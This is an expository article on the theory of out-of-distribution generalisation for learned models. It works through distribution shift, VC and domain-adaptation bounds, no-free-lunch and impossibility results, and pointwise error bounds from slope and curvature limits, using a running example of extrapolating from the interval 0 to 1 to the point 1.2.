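# Why out-of-distribution guarantees for learned models are local and conditional

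## What an out-of-distribution guarantee says

A learned model is a rule that a computer program has fitted to examples. For instance, a program can use a large collection of emails that users have marked as spam or not spam to produce a filter for new email. Some of the new email will be unlike anything in the collection. An out-of-distribution guarantee is a mathematical limit on how wrong a model can be on such inputs. Reading one mostly means working out which inputs it covers and under what assumptions about them.

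### Models, errors and distributions

The *target function* f is the true relation between input and output underlying the examples. For the spam filter, f takes an email and returns the verdict its recipient would give. The *model* h is the program's approximation of f. The *error function* e(x) = f(x) − h(x) is the difference between the two at an input x.

A *loss* turns that gap into a penalty that is never negative and grows with the misfit. For a numerical prediction, the loss can be the size of e(x). For a yes-or-no verdict, it is usually 1 when the model is wrong and 0 when it is right. The *average error* is the mean loss over some set of inputs, so for a spam filter it is the share of emails put in the wrong folder. The average doesn't show how the errors are spread across inputs. A numerical model with an average error of 0.01 may miss by 0.01 on every input, or miss by 1 on one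 input in a hundred and be exact on the rest.

Theorists describe the source of a model's inputs with a probability distribution, which assigns a probability to every region of the space of possible inputs. The *training distribution* P produced the examples the model learned from, and the *test distribution* Q produces the inputs it receives in use. The *support* of a distribution is, roughly, the region where it produces data. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, use the exact definition, under which a point belongs to the support if every neighbourhood of it, however small, has positive probability. If P spreads its probability evenly over the numbers from 0 to 1, its support is that interval, and 1.2 lies outside it.

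### Three ways for data to change

Each example is a pair, an input x with its output y. The probability of a pair can be written as a product of two factors in two ways: P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x), or P(x, y) = P(y) · P(x | y), where the vertical bar means "given". The usual names for distribution shift indicate which factor changes and which stays the same.

In *covariate shift*, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes while the relation from input to output, P(y | x), stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night.

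In *label shift*, the distribution of outputs, P(y), changes, while the distribution of inputs for each output, P(x | y), stays the same. Medical diagnosis is the standard example because diseases cause symptoms, as Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift* explains. An epidemic raises the share of patients who have the disease but doesn't change its symptoms.

*Concept shift* is a change in the relation P(y | x). *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) illustrates it with a change of threshold. If doctors lower the cutoff for high blood pressure, some patients get a new label even though nothing about them has changed.

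The phrase "out of distribution" covers all of these kinds of shift without distinguishing them. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes this point about agents that learn by trial and error, where the starting state, the observations, the workings of the environment, the reward, or several of these may have changed. The kinds can also overlap. *Dive into Deep Learning* notes that the assumptions of covariate shift and label shift can both hold when the input determines the output with certainty.

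Covariate shift requires the relation from input to output to be the same in training and in use, but the training distribution P determines that relation only where it produces data. Chen and Xia prove that once Q gives probability to places outside the support of P, the average of a training-time relation over Q can take arbitrary values, because P doesn't determine the relation there. For example, if the training inputs cover only the range from 0 to 1, two relations that agree on that range and differ at 1.2 both describe the training distribution correctly. For an input outside the support, one therefore has to assume that the relation has not changed. The natural way to do this is to posit a single target function f, defined on old and new inputs alike, and then restrict f in some way that lets the old inputs carry information about the new ones.

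### The guarantee for unchanged data

Learning theory has a strong result for the case in which the data distribution does not shift. In *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* (1989), Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues worked out how many examples a learner needs. One of their illustrations is the concept of "medium build" in men, defined as a weight between 150 and 185 pounds and a height between 5'4" and 6'0". This concept is a rectangle on a chart of weight against height, and the learner does not know its edges. The learner receives the weights and heights of m randomly chosen men, each correctly labeled, and returns the smallest upright rectangle that contains every man of medium build in the sample.

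That rectangle always sits inside the true one, so the learner errs only in the margin between the two. Blumer and colleagues lay four strips along the inside edges of the true rectangle, each just wide enough to have probability ε/4 under P. If the sample contains a man in every strip, the uncovered margin has probability less than ε. The chance that m independent draws all miss a particular strip is at most (1 − ε/4)^m, which is no more than e^(−mε/4) (here e is the constant 2.718…). The chance of missing at least one of the four is then at most 4e^(−mε/4), and this falls to a chosen failure probability δ once

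m ≥ (4/ε) ln(4/δ).

For ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, that comes to 351 men. With probability at least 95%, the learned rectangle will misjudge at most 5% of men.

The general theorem replaces rectangles with any class of yes-or-no rules that has a finite *VC dimension* d, a measure of the richness of the class: it is the size of the largest set of points that rules from the class can label in every possible way. If the target belongs to the class, and the learner returns any rule from the class that fits all the examples, then

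m ≥ max[ (4/ε) log₂(2/δ), (8d/ε) log₂(13/ε) ]

examples are enough for error at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. Upright rectangles in the plane have d = 4, so the general formula asks for 5,135 men where the tailored argument needed 351. That is the price of covering every such class at once.

Writers often call this result distribution-free because it holds for every P and the learner doesn't need to know P. But the training examples and the people on whom the error is measured must come from the same P. The proof depends on this, because a low-probability strip adds little error only if new people are as unlikely to fall in it as the people in the sample were. Suppose every man in the database is between 5'6" and 5'10" tall. The learned rectangle will stop at 5'10" or below, and it may be almost perfect on men like those in the database. But if every man in a new group is 5'11"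 and weighs 170 pounds, all of them are of medium build and the model will classify all of them as not. These errors don't contradict the theorem, because it doesn't cover a group drawn from a different distribution. Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, restate the result of Blumer and colleagues and stress that such bounds need the training and test distributions to be identical.

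### The general form of a bound under shift

To cover changed data, a bound needs an extra term. Raginsky and Recht (2026), in *Separating Geometry from Probability in the Analysis of Generalization*, whose own theory does without probability, write the general form as

test error ≤ training error + dissimilarity between the test data and the training data.

Test error can exceed the error observed in training for two reasons. First, the observed error comes from a finite sample, and the average over all of P may be higher. Second, the average over Q may be higher still. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) assigns the first gap to classical theory and the second to out-of-distribution theory. More examples from P will close the first gap but need not narrow the second. For example, data on a million men between 5'6" and 5'10" contain no information about a man who is 5'11".

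The dissimilarity term has taken many shapes. An early one comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, who studied yes-or-no models and had the spam filter in mind: a company trains it on the email of current users and wants it to work for a new one. They proved that

test error ≤ training error + d₁(P, Q) + the average difference between the two labelling rules.

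Both errors are averages over the whole distribution, and d₁ is twice the largest gap between the probabilities that P and Q give to any one region. It ranges from 0, when the distributions are the same, to 2, when they do not overlap. The last term accounts for concept shift. It is the average disagreement between the new user and the old ones about what spam is, taken over P or Q, whichever gives the smaller value.

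A form of the guarantee now in common use also has three terms, and *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Stavropoulos, 2026) presents it as standard. The first term is the training error. The second is a *discrepancy*, which compares P and Q only by where models of a given class disagree with each other. The third is a *joint error* λ, the smallest sum of training and test error that any single model in the class can reach. The discrepancy can be much smaller than d₁ because it ignores differences between P and Q that no model in the class could detect.

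All these inequalities are true, but any of them can be useless. If the loss never exceeds 1 and the right-hand side is 1.4, the bound is *vacuous*, meaning that it rules out no possible value of the loss.

### Which test data the claim covers

Two bounds that look alike can differ greatly in strength because they hold for different sets of test distributions. Logicians call the part of a statement that fixes its range, such as "for every Q" or "for some Q", the quantifier. The bound from Blumer and colleagues covers only a single distribution, Q = P.

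Aaronson and colleagues prove a much broader guarantee. Suppose each input has n features, and the target and the model each depend on at most k of them. Their theorem then covers every test distribution Q that matches the training distribution P on the features that the target or the model uses, however much Q differs on the rest. The number of examples needed grows, up to logarithmic factors, like (d + k log n)/ε, where d now bounds the VC dimension of the rules on any k features. Their example is a network that learns to tell cats from dogs on photos whose top-left pixel is always red. If neither the target nor the network uses that pixel, changing it to yellow does no harm. But a network that swaps "cat" and "dog" whenever the pixel is not red would have fitted the training photos equally well. Because that network uses the pixel, and P and Q differ on it, the theorem does not apply.

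A bound that holds "for every Q" may also require data from Q. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) contains a theorem for an arbitrary distribution of test prompts, but the theorem relies on a sample of scored prompts from that same distribution. The bound combines the model's performance on that sample with a margin for sampling error, which shrinks like one over the square root of the number of prompts. This is a respectable result, but it doesn't help someone who must decide before any test data exist.

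A *universal guarantee* would bound the loss on every test distribution without assuming any link to the training data. To be useful, the bound would also have to be a single number below the worst possible loss. The inequality of Ben-David and colleagues holds for every pair P and Q, but it is not a universal guarantee because its bound rises as Q moves away from P. Impossibility results rule out a useful universal guarantee. Theorists can instead prove bounds that are local, conditional, or both. A *local bound* holds only within a stated region around the training data, or within a stated distance from it. A *conditional bound* holds only if certain named assumptions are true. Many bounds are both, but the theorem of Aaronson and colleagues is conditional and hardly local, since P and Q may have no region in common as long as they match on the relevant features.

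The word "analytic" also causes confusion because it has two independent senses. An *analytic bound* is one derived mathematically, rather than measured by running the model on test data with known answers. An *analytic function* equals its own power series near every point, which is a far stronger property than being smooth. Most analytic bounds concern functions that nobody assumes to be analytic.

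### A model on the interval from 0 to 1

In a small example, a model h takes a number and returns a number. It is within 0.01 of the target function f everywhere on the interval from 0 to 1, so |e(x)| ≤ 0.01 there. To compare the bounds, we can ask how large |e(1.2)| can be.

The assumptions in this example favor the model. The error is at most 0.01 at every point of the training interval, not just on average, and there is no sampling noise or failure probability δ. The target function is the same for old and new inputs, so there is no concept shift. The only remaining difficulty is that the query lies 0.2 from the nearest point of the training interval. Each bound derived later is for this same query, and the bounds differ widely depending on what they assume about f.

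Ben-David and colleagues state their inequality for yes-or-no models, but the argument carries over to outputs between 0 and 1, so suppose for now that f and h stay in that range. Let P be uniform over the interval and let Q put all its probability on 1.2. The training error is at most 0.01 and the labelling rules do not differ, but P and Q do not overlap, so d₁ = 2 and the bound on |e(1.2)| is 2.01. This bound is vacuous because two numbers between 0 and 1 can never differ by more than 1. It would be the same for a query at 1.0001, because d₁ depends on the overlap between two distributions, not on how far apart they are.

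## Why no guarantee can cover every change of distribution

### A bump beyond the training interval

In the running example, the training data cover the interval from 0 to 1 and the query is at 1.2. Let b be a function that is 0 up to 1 and equals exp(−1/(x − 1)) for x above 1. At 1.2 its value is e^(−5), or about 0.0067. For any number M, define a new target

f_M(x) = f(x) + M · e⁵ · b(x).

f_M and f are identical up to 1 but differ by M at 1.2. If h matched f at 1.2, its error under f_M would be M, which can be a million.

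All the training data come from the interval on which the two targets agree, so no amount of data can distinguish f from f_M, even with exact values at every point of the interval. Given the same examples, a training procedure returns the same h whichever target is true. The covariate shift assumption doesn't rule out the bump, because each f_M is a fixed relation that holds for both old and new inputs.

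Smoothness doesn't exclude it either, if smoothness only means having derivatives of every order. For x above 1, each derivative of b is exp(−1/(x − 1)) multiplied by a polynomial in 1/(x − 1). As x falls toward 1, the exponential shrinks faster than any power of 1/(x − 1) grows, so every derivative tends to 0, matching the zero derivatives on the left. If f is infinitely differentiable, so is f_M, and all their derivatives agree at x = 1.

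If outputs must lie between 0 and 1, the bump cannot be arbitrarily tall. But smoothly blending f with a constant still gives a target that equals f for inputs up to 1 and takes any chosen value between 0 and 1 at 1.2. The only guarantee left comes from the output range. A prediction of 0.5 at 1.2 will miss by at most 0.5, whether or not the model has seen any data.

### Hume, Goodman and one pixel

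Aaronson and colleagues trace this problem to David Hume, who asked what rational grounds anyone has for expecting the Sun to rise tomorrow, and to a riddle that Nelson Goodman posed in 1946. In their version of the riddle, "grue" means green until January 1, 2030, and blue thereafter. Every emerald examined so far is as good evidence that emeralds are grue as that they are green. The function f_M is a grue-like version of f, with the point 1 in place of the date.

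Goodman argued that "green" is simpler than "grue" only relative to a vocabulary. In ours, "grue" seems contrived because its definition includes a date. Let "bleen" mean blue until 2030 and green thereafter. To people who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as their basic color words, "green" would seem contrived, because they would have to define it as grue until 2030 and bleen thereafter.

Aaronson and colleagues' cat-and-dog classifier raises the same difficulty. The rule that swaps "cat" and "dog" whenever the top-left pixel is not red is an XOR ("exclusive or"). It answers "dog" when exactly one of the statements "the animal is a dog" and "the pixel is not red" is true. Aaronson and colleagues point out that a neural network can represent this rule about as easily as the intended one, so a preference for small networks would hardly separate them. One could also describe the available rules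 so that the XOR rule is the natural one to express, and a learner built on that description would return it.

They conclude that even when the training distribution, the test distribution, the sample and the class of rules are all fixed, success on new data still depends on which rules the learner favors by default. They propose preferring rules that use few features, but this works only once someone has decided what counts as a feature.

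### Averaging over every target function

The bump shows that a model can fail on a single awkward target. In 1996 David Wolpert published a result, now known as a *no-free-lunch theorem*, about the average over all targets. In its simplest form, there are finitely many inputs, each with the output yes or no. The learner gets the correct outputs for some inputs, and we measure its error on the rest. Averaged over every possible target function, with each counted equally, every learner's error is exactly 1/2.

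For example, suppose there are five inputs, each with the output yes or no, and the training data cover three of them. Four targets remain possible, because each of the two unseen inputs may have either output. Whatever the learner predicts for those two, both predictions are right for one target, both are wrong for another, and exactly one is right for the other two, so the average error over the four targets is 1/2. The average is the same for any number of unseen inputs, because at each of them half of the remaining targets have the output yes.

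The theorem applies to sensible and foolish procedures alike. Cross-validation, a standard way to choose between two learning methods, holds back part of the data, trains both methods on the rest, and keeps the one that does better on the held-back part. Averaged over all targets, it has the same error on unseen inputs as a policy that keeps the one that does worse.

A method that beats guessing on some targets must do worse than guessing on others, and the gains and losses cancel when every target counts equally. A method can therefore only be good relative to some restriction on the targets. Methods can still differ in how well they do on the problems people actually have.

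The guarantee for unchanged data also needs such a restriction. Blumer and colleagues assume that the target belongs to a class with a small VC dimension. If the class contained every yes-or-no function on N inputs, its VC dimension would be N, and their formula would require more than 29N examples, far more than there are inputs.

### Adding unlabelled test inputs

So far the learner has had no information about the test distribution, but in practice it often has some. For example, a company can collect a new user's email before the user has marked any of it as spam. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, asked how much such data can achieve. Their learner receives m labelled examples from P and n unlabelled inputs from Q, may use them in any way, and is scored by its error on Q. They considered three assumptions: similar inputs (a small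 discrepancy between P and Q), a shared classifier (a small joint error λ) and covariate shift.

If the training and test inputs have similar distributions and one classifier does well on both, the test error cannot be much larger than the training error. Ben-David and colleagues proved that assuming covariate shift cannot replace either condition.

Their constructions use threshold rules on the numbers from 0 to 1, which output 1 below some threshold and 0 at or above it. Two threshold rules disagree only on the interval between their thresholds, so the discrepancy compares P and Q only on intervals.

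Training and test distributions can be similar even when no classifier under consideration does well on both. Suppose the 100 training inputs are 0.005, 0.015, ..., 0.995 and the 100 test inputs are 0, 0.01, ..., 0.99, with all inputs in each set equally likely. The numbers of training and test inputs in any interval differ by at most one, so the two distributions are very similar by this measure. Suppose also that every training input has the label 0 and every test input has the label 1. Covariate shift holds because no input occurs in both sets, so none has two labels. The rule "always 0" is perfect in training and wrong on every test input. No threshold does well on both sets, and λ is 0.99.

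A better learner cannot avoid this problem. Suppose the test inputs either all have the label 1 or all have the label 0. Both labellings fit the training labels, and the unlabelled test inputs are the same in both cases, so the learner receives the same data and returns the same classifier. At each test input, that classifier is right under one labelling and wrong under the other. Its two test errors therefore add up to 1, and at least one of them is 1/2 or more. So for any learner and any sample sizes m and n, one of the two labellings gives a test error of at least 1/2 with probability at least 1/2. Tossing a coin for each input would do about as well. If the true labels are all 0, then λ is 0 and ordinary training succeeds completely, but the learner's data are the same as in the case where it fails on every test input.

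### When reweighting helps and when it harms

The classical remedy for covariate shift is *reweighting*, which counts a training example more heavily if its input is more common in Q than in P and fits a model to the weighted examples. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) lists two known weaknesses: the weighted estimates can have a large variance, and the method does not apply where the training data fail to cover the test inputs. Ben-David and colleagues show that reweighting can also turn a good classifier into a bad one, using a construction in which a shared classifier exists but the inputs are not similar.

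Spread the training inputs over the whole range from 0 to 1, and let the test inputs fall only between 0.95 and 1. The training labels are 0 between 0.85 and 0.95, and 1 everywhere else. On these data the best threshold is 0.85, which gives the wrong answer only on the last 5% of inputs. A threshold of 1 would be wrong on the 10% between 0.85 and 0.95. Reweighting, however, ignores almost everything below 0.95. The examples that remain all have the label 1, so the threshold moves to 1. Whether this is an improvement depends on labels that the learner never sees:

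| | Test inputs have label 1 | Test inputs have label 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Test error after ordinary training | 1 | 0 |
| Test error after reweighting | 0 | 1 |
| Joint error λ | 0.10 | 0.05 |

For covariate shift to hold in both columns, the training labels above 0.95 must not determine the test labels there. Ben-David and colleagues arrange this by interleaving the inputs again. Above 0.95, the training inputs are on the odd-numbered points of a fine grid and the test inputs are on the even-numbered points. They then reuse the argument from two labellings to show that every learner can fail, not only the two in the table.

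These constructions also show why covariate shift is such a weak assumption. It only forbids an input from having different labels in training and in use. When the space of possible inputs is much larger than either sample, hardly any input appears in both, so almost any pattern of labels is consistent with covariate shift. Requiring P to give some probability to every input that Q can produce is not enough. A tiny probability on each missing input meets that requirement, but the learner still fails unless its training sample is large enough to contain those inputs.

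Interleaved grids are artificial, and they would be harmless if nearby inputs had to have the same label. But that is an additional assumption about f, which covariate shift does not include.

Another remedy is to train a network to learn features whose distribution is the same in the training and test data, and to classify from those features alone. Zhao et al., in *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation*, proved that this forces some error on the training or test data when the label proportions differ. Suppose 30% of the training email is spam and 70% of the test email is. If the features have the same distribution in both, any classifier that uses only the features marks the same share of email as spam, say r. Its training error is at least the gap between r and 30%, and its test error is at least the gap between r and 70%. The two errors therefore add up to at least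 40%, so no classifier that uses only these features can be accurate on both.

### How many examples would be enough

In the failures so far, the training and test inputs barely overlap or do not overlap at all. Ben-David and Urner (2012), in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, assumed a generous overlap and counted the examples a learner would need. There are N possible inputs, and covariate shift holds. P gives every set of inputs at least half the probability that Q gives it. The class contains only the rules "always 1" and "always 0", one of which is perfect on Q, and the discrepancy is 0. A single labelled test example would show which rule is the right one. Without any, as Redko, Morvant and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory*, state the result, no learner can guarantee error at most ε with probability 1 − δ, where ε + δ is below 1/2, unless

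m + n ≥ √((1 − 2(ε + δ)) · N).

One case that meets all these conditions shows where the square root comes from. Let P be uniform over all N inputs, half labeled 1 and half labeled 0, and let Q be uniform over one of these halves, which the learner has to identify. If the halves follow no pattern, the only clue is an input that occurs in both samples. As in the birthday problem, such overlaps become likely only when the samples contain roughly √N inputs. If each input is a set of answers to 100 yes-or-no questions, then N = 2^100, and for ε = δ = 0.05 the bound requires about 10^15 examples.

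Requiring nearby inputs to share a label doesn't remove the difficulty when inputs have many dimensions. Let the inputs be points in a d-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, and suppose that inputs with opposite labels are always at least a distance 1/L apart, for some L above 1. The bound then becomes

m + n ≥ √((L + 1)^d · (1 − 2(ε + δ))).

For L = 9 and d = 20, with ε and δ as before, it comes to about 9 billion.

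Ben-David and Urner also describe settings in which nearly all of these examples can be unlabelled test inputs, which are often much easier to get than labels. The number of labelled examples needed then depends on the VC dimension in the usual way. One of their methods divides the cube into small boxes, discards every labelled example whose box contains no test input, and fits a rule to the rest. The proof assumes that labels do not change within a box that test inputs can reach, that P gives the relevant boxes enough probability, and that some rule in the class fits the test labels with a margin.

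A learner sometimes needs test inputs even when it knows every label. Redko and colleagues recount an example with three inputs on a line, −1, 0 and 1, labeled 1, 0 and 1. P covers all three inputs and the learner knows their labels, but it must return a rule that cuts the line at one point and assigns 1 to one side and 0 to the other. The test distribution Q puts half its weight on 0 and the other half either all on −1 or all on 1. Each of these two distributions has a perfect rule, but no single cut gets all three inputs right, so any rule chosen before seeing test inputs has an error of at least 1/2 on one of them.

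### Training data from several sources

Training data often come from several sources, such as different hospitals. Theorists have tested whether a method can use the differences between sources to infer what will stay constant at a new one. Their tests rely on *minimax* lower bounds. No method can keep its error below such a bound on every problem in a stated collection.

*On the Limitations of General Purpose Domain Generalisation Methods* (2022) contains bounds of this kind for several settings, including one where any two sources can differ only by a limited amount. No method can do significantly better in any of these settings than ordinary training, which minimises the average error on the data. Wang, Wu and Zhang attribute the difficulty to having too few sources, and they prove a lower bound on how many sources any learner needs before its error at a new source is small.

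*Generalization Bounds for Out-of-distribution Generalization*, a paper presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, adds a lower bound on the error itself, and its results imply a no-free-lunch theorem. It also shows that, under some conditions, ordinary training over all the sources comes within a logarithmic factor of the best achievable error rate, without estimating how far the new source lies from the old ones. This is consistent with results on DomainBed, a collection of benchmarks on which specially designed methods have failed to beat ordinary training. But if the best achievable error is large, the error from ordinary training will be large too.

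### The world is not a random function

A natural objection is that real target functions are not drawn at random. Most of the functions in Wolpert's average are patternless tables of outputs, and people rarely train models on such tables. Emeralds have so far stayed green, and Ben-David and colleagues grant that what animals, people and machines learn in one setting often works in another.

This objection is correct about Wolpert's theorem. Once some targets are more likely than others, the averages need not cancel, and one method can be better than another. But the objection does not apply to the bump or the arguments from two labellings, because they involve no average. One exception, however unlikely, is enough to disprove a guarantee for every target and every test distribution.

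The claim that real targets are unlike random ones is itself an assumption, so the objection doesn't remove the need for one. To derive a bound, we also have to specify how real targets differ. One proposal is that simpler functions are more likely, where a function is simpler if the shortest computer program for it is shorter. If that is true, cross-validation does better on average than choosing the model with the worst cross-validation score. But no algorithm can compute the length of the shortest program in general, and this length is defined only up to a constant that depends on the programming language. Goodman's riddle therefore applies here too, because a language with "grue" as a basic word has a shorter program for grue than for green.

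A more explicit approach is to choose a probability distribution over whole problems. *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2025) defines a problem as a training distribution, a test distribution and a true classifier, and assumes that the learner's problem is drawn from a distribution over such problems. The learner can then weight candidate labellings by their probability given the data. This is a sensible alternative to both the uniform average and the worst case, but the resulting figures are only as good as the chosen distribution over problems. When two labellings agree on everything the learner can observe, their relative probability depends only on that distribution.

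Ben-David and colleagues want any assumption about how training and test data are related to be one that an expert in the subject can judge, that has a precise mathematical form, and that is strong enough to yield a guarantee. Their impression in 2010 was that very few of the assumptions in use met all three requirements. A limit on how fast the target can change is a promising candidate, at least where an expert knows the process behind the data. In the running example, a bump that reaches a height of 1 at 1.2 has to climb from 0 over a distance of 0.2, which takes an average slope of 5. A known limit on the target's slope thus limits how tall a hidden bump can be.

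## Bounds at a single point from limits on slope and curvature

### A limit on slope

The usual measure of a function's steepness is the *Lipschitz constant*, written L, which is the largest ratio of change in output to change in input over all pairs of points in a region. If the target f has the constant L_f, then any two points x and x₀ in the region satisfy

|f(x) − f(x₀)| ≤ L_f · |x − x₀|.

The model h satisfies the same inequality with its own constant L_h. Now let x be the query and x₀ the nearest training point. The error at x is the error at x₀ plus the change in f and minus the change in h between the two points:

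e(x) = e(x₀) + [f(x) − f(x₀)] − [h(x) − h(x₀)].

By the triangle inequality, the size of a sum is at most the sum of the sizes of its parts, so

|e(x)| ≤ |e(x₀)| + (L_f + L_h) · |x − x₀|.

The two constants add up because f may rise while h falls.

In the running example, let both constants be 2. The nearest training point is 1, the error there is at most 0.01, and the distance to the query is 0.2. The bound is

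|e(1.2)| ≤ 0.01 + 4 × 0.2 = 0.81.

This guarantee is weak for outputs between 0 and 1, but it does rule something out, unlike the 2.01 from the overlap between P and Q. The bound grows with distance. It is 0.0104 for a query at 1.0001 and reaches 1, where it no longer rules anything out, at a distance of about 0.25.

No bound smaller than 0.81 holds without further assumptions. Let the model h be 0.5 on the training interval and then fall with slope 2, and let the target f be 0.51 on the interval and then rise with slope 2. Both functions satisfy their limits and stay between 0 and 1. At 1.2, f is 0.91 and h is 0.1, so the error is exactly 0.81.

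In practice we do know more, because anyone who has the model can run it at 1.2. The target at 1 is within 0.01 of h(1), and it can move by at most 0.4 on the way to 1.2, so

|e(1.2)| ≤ 0.41 + |h(1.2) − h(1)|.

If the model's output is the same at 1 and 1.2, the bound is 0.41. It reaches 0.81 only if the output changes as fast as the model's slope limit allows. One can also limit the slope of the error function e directly. If a model tracks the slopes of f as well as its values, the slope of e might be at most 0.5, and the bound would then be 0.11. But a small error on the training interval does not imply a small limit on the slope of e, since e can zigzag steeply between −0.01 and 0.01.

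### Distance in many dimensions

Training data in the example fill an interval. Real training data are finitely many points with gaps between them, and the same inequality covers the gaps. Knuth, Chou and colleagues (2020), in *Planning with Learned Dynamics*, state it for a whole region D:

largest error in D ≤ e_T + L_e · b_T.

Here e_T is the largest error at any training point in D, L_e is the Lipschitz constant of the error function, and b_T is the largest distance from any point in D to its nearest training point. In the paper's example, D is the interval from −1 to 2, with e_T = 0.1161, L_e = 0.1919 and b_T = 0.3633, so the error is at most about 0.186 anywhere in D.

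With one input feature, a modest number of samples makes b_T tiny, but with many features almost no practical number is enough. Suppose the inputs fill a d-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, and let the distance between two inputs be their largest difference in any one feature. The points within r of a given sample then form a cube of side 2r and volume (2r)^d. Since n of these smaller cubes have a total volume of at most n(2r)^d, they can cover all the inputs only if r is at least n^(−1/d)/2. The table applies this bound to a million samples in the best possible arrangement, with a training error of 0.01 and L_e = 4.

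| Number of features d | Smallest possible b_T | Bound on the error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000005 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.0005 | 0.012 |
| 6 | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| 20 | 0.25 | 1.01 |
| 100 | 0.44 | 1.75 |

With 20 features and a million samples, about 99% of the cube is more than 0.2 from every sample. So most queries are at least as far from the data as 1.2 is from the training interval, even without a distribution shift. *Gentle Local Robustness implies Generalization* (Than, Phan and Vu, 2024) raises a similar objection to an earlier bound for data from an unchanged distribution, because that bound divides the input space into small cells whose number can grow exponentially with the dimension. Real data usually occupy only a small part of such a cube, and a distance measure suited to them may put queries much closer to the samples, but choosing that measure adds an assumption.

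### A limit on curvature

A Lipschitz limit allows the error function to have a sharp corner. In the worst case above, e is flat at 0.01 up to 1 and then climbs with slope 4. A limit on curvature rules out this corner. Suppose the second derivative of e is at most 2 in absolute value everywhere from 0 to 1.2. A small error on the training interval then forces a small slope at 1, because if e were steep at 1, it would also be steep just before 1 and would leave the range from −0.01 to 0.01 within the training interval.

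To find out how small, let s be the slope of e at 1 and take a step of length t back into the training interval. Taylor's theorem gives

e(1 − t) = e(1) − s·t + ½·e″(ξ)·t²

for some point ξ between 1 − t and 1. Since e″ is at most 2,

s·t ≤ e(1) − e(1 − t) + t² ≤ 0.02 + t².

Dividing by t gives s ≤ 0.02/t + t. This holds for every t up to 1, so we can pick the t that makes the right-hand side smallest. That is t = √0.02, or about 0.141, and it gives s ≤ 0.283. The same argument with the signs reversed covers negative slopes. A step of 0.2 forward from 1 then gives

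|e(1.2)| ≤ 0.01 + 0.283 × 0.2 + ½ × 2 × 0.2² ≈ 0.107.

About 0.057 of this comes from the unknown slope at 1 and 0.04 from the curvature beyond it. For a training error of at most δ, a curvature of at most M and a distance r, the general formula is

|e| ≤ δ + 2√(δM)·r + ½·M·r²,

as long as the training interval is at least 2√(δ/M) long. The derivation uses the error at only two points, 1 and roughly 0.859.

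This bound is also the best possible under its assumption. Let e equal −0.01 up to x = 0.859 and −0.01 + (x − 0.859)² after that. It reaches 0.01 at 1 and 0.107 at 1.2. Its second derivative jumps from 0 to 2 at 0.859, but the jump can be smoothed with an arbitrarily small change to the value at 1.2.

The bound drops from 0.81 to 0.107 because the second assumption is stronger. With slope limits alone, accuracy on the training interval does not constrain the direction in which e leaves it. With the curvature limit it does, and e can have a slope of at most 0.683 at 1.2. But someone has to justify the curvature limit for f and h together. Many neural networks are piecewise linear, and h has no second derivative at their corners. For such a network one would have to put the curvature limit on f alone and treat the model's outputs on the training interval as measurements of f with an error of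 up to 0.01.

The second-order bound also grows with the square of the distance. For outputs between 0 and 1, it becomes vacuous at a distance of 0.86. If outputs are unbounded, the Lipschitz bound is smaller beyond a distance of about 3.7. The argument extends to third and higher derivatives, and the functions with suitable limits on all their derivatives are the analytic functions.

### Limits taken from the training region

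The constants so far have been assumed. In *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference*, Pfister and Bühlmann (2024) get theirs from the training data by assuming that the target's derivatives are no more extreme outside the support than inside it. They bound the target itself rather than a model's error. They allow noisy outputs, so f(x) is the average output at x or a quantile such as the median.

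To use the method, one first picks an order q. The assumption is that in every direction, the q-th derivative of f over the whole input space stays within the range of values it takes on the support. For q = 1 and a single feature, let a be the smallest slope on the support and b the largest. Every point x₀ of the support then limits the target at any x to its right:

f(x₀) + a·(x − x₀) ≤ f(x) ≤ f(x₀) + b·(x − x₀).

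Pfister and Bühlmann call x₀ an anchor point. Since the inequality holds for every anchor, they take the highest of the lower bounds and the lowest of the upper bounds. For larger q, they take the Taylor expansion of f at the anchor and use the most extreme q-th derivative found on the support in its last term. On the support, both bounds equal f.

For example, let f(x) = x² on the interval from 0 to 1. Its slopes run from 0 to 2, so the first-order bounds at 1.2 are 1 and 1.4. If the target continues as x², its value at 1.2 is 1.44, above the upper bound. The first-order assumption fails because the slope at 1.2 is 2.4, more than any slope on the interval. The second-order assumption holds because the second derivative is 2 everywhere, and both second-order bounds equal 1.44. But if the target continues from 1 in a straight line with slope 2, its value at 1.2 is 1.4, so the first-order bounds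 are correct and the second-order bounds are wrong. The training data are the same in both cases, so we can't use them to choose between the orders.

The bounds are most misleading when f is constant on the training interval. All its derivatives there are 0, so the bounds coincide at that constant for every q, even though f may have a bump at 1.2. The width between the bounds measures the uncertainty that remains if the assumption is true, and it can be zero even when the assumption is false.

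Pfister and Bühlmann's main theorem shows that any function lies between the bounds everywhere if it agrees with f on the support and its q-th derivatives stay within the range of f's q-th derivatives there. The theorem also includes a partial converse. If the input space is closed and bounded, some sequence of functions that obey the derivative limits comes arbitrarily close to the upper bound across the whole space, and another does the same for the lower bound. The width of the bounds is therefore not the result of a loose proof. The converse is partial because these functions need to match f on the support only in the limit.

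The midpoint of the bounds is the prediction with the smallest worst-case mean squared error under the assumption. The lower bound for a low quantile and the upper bound for a high quantile form a prediction interval for a new output. The gap between the bounds, divided by the typical size of the noise, serves as an extrapolation score, and Pfister and Bühlmann advise caution where it is above 1. If f depends on only one feature, an input can be very far from the data in every other feature and still have a score of 0.

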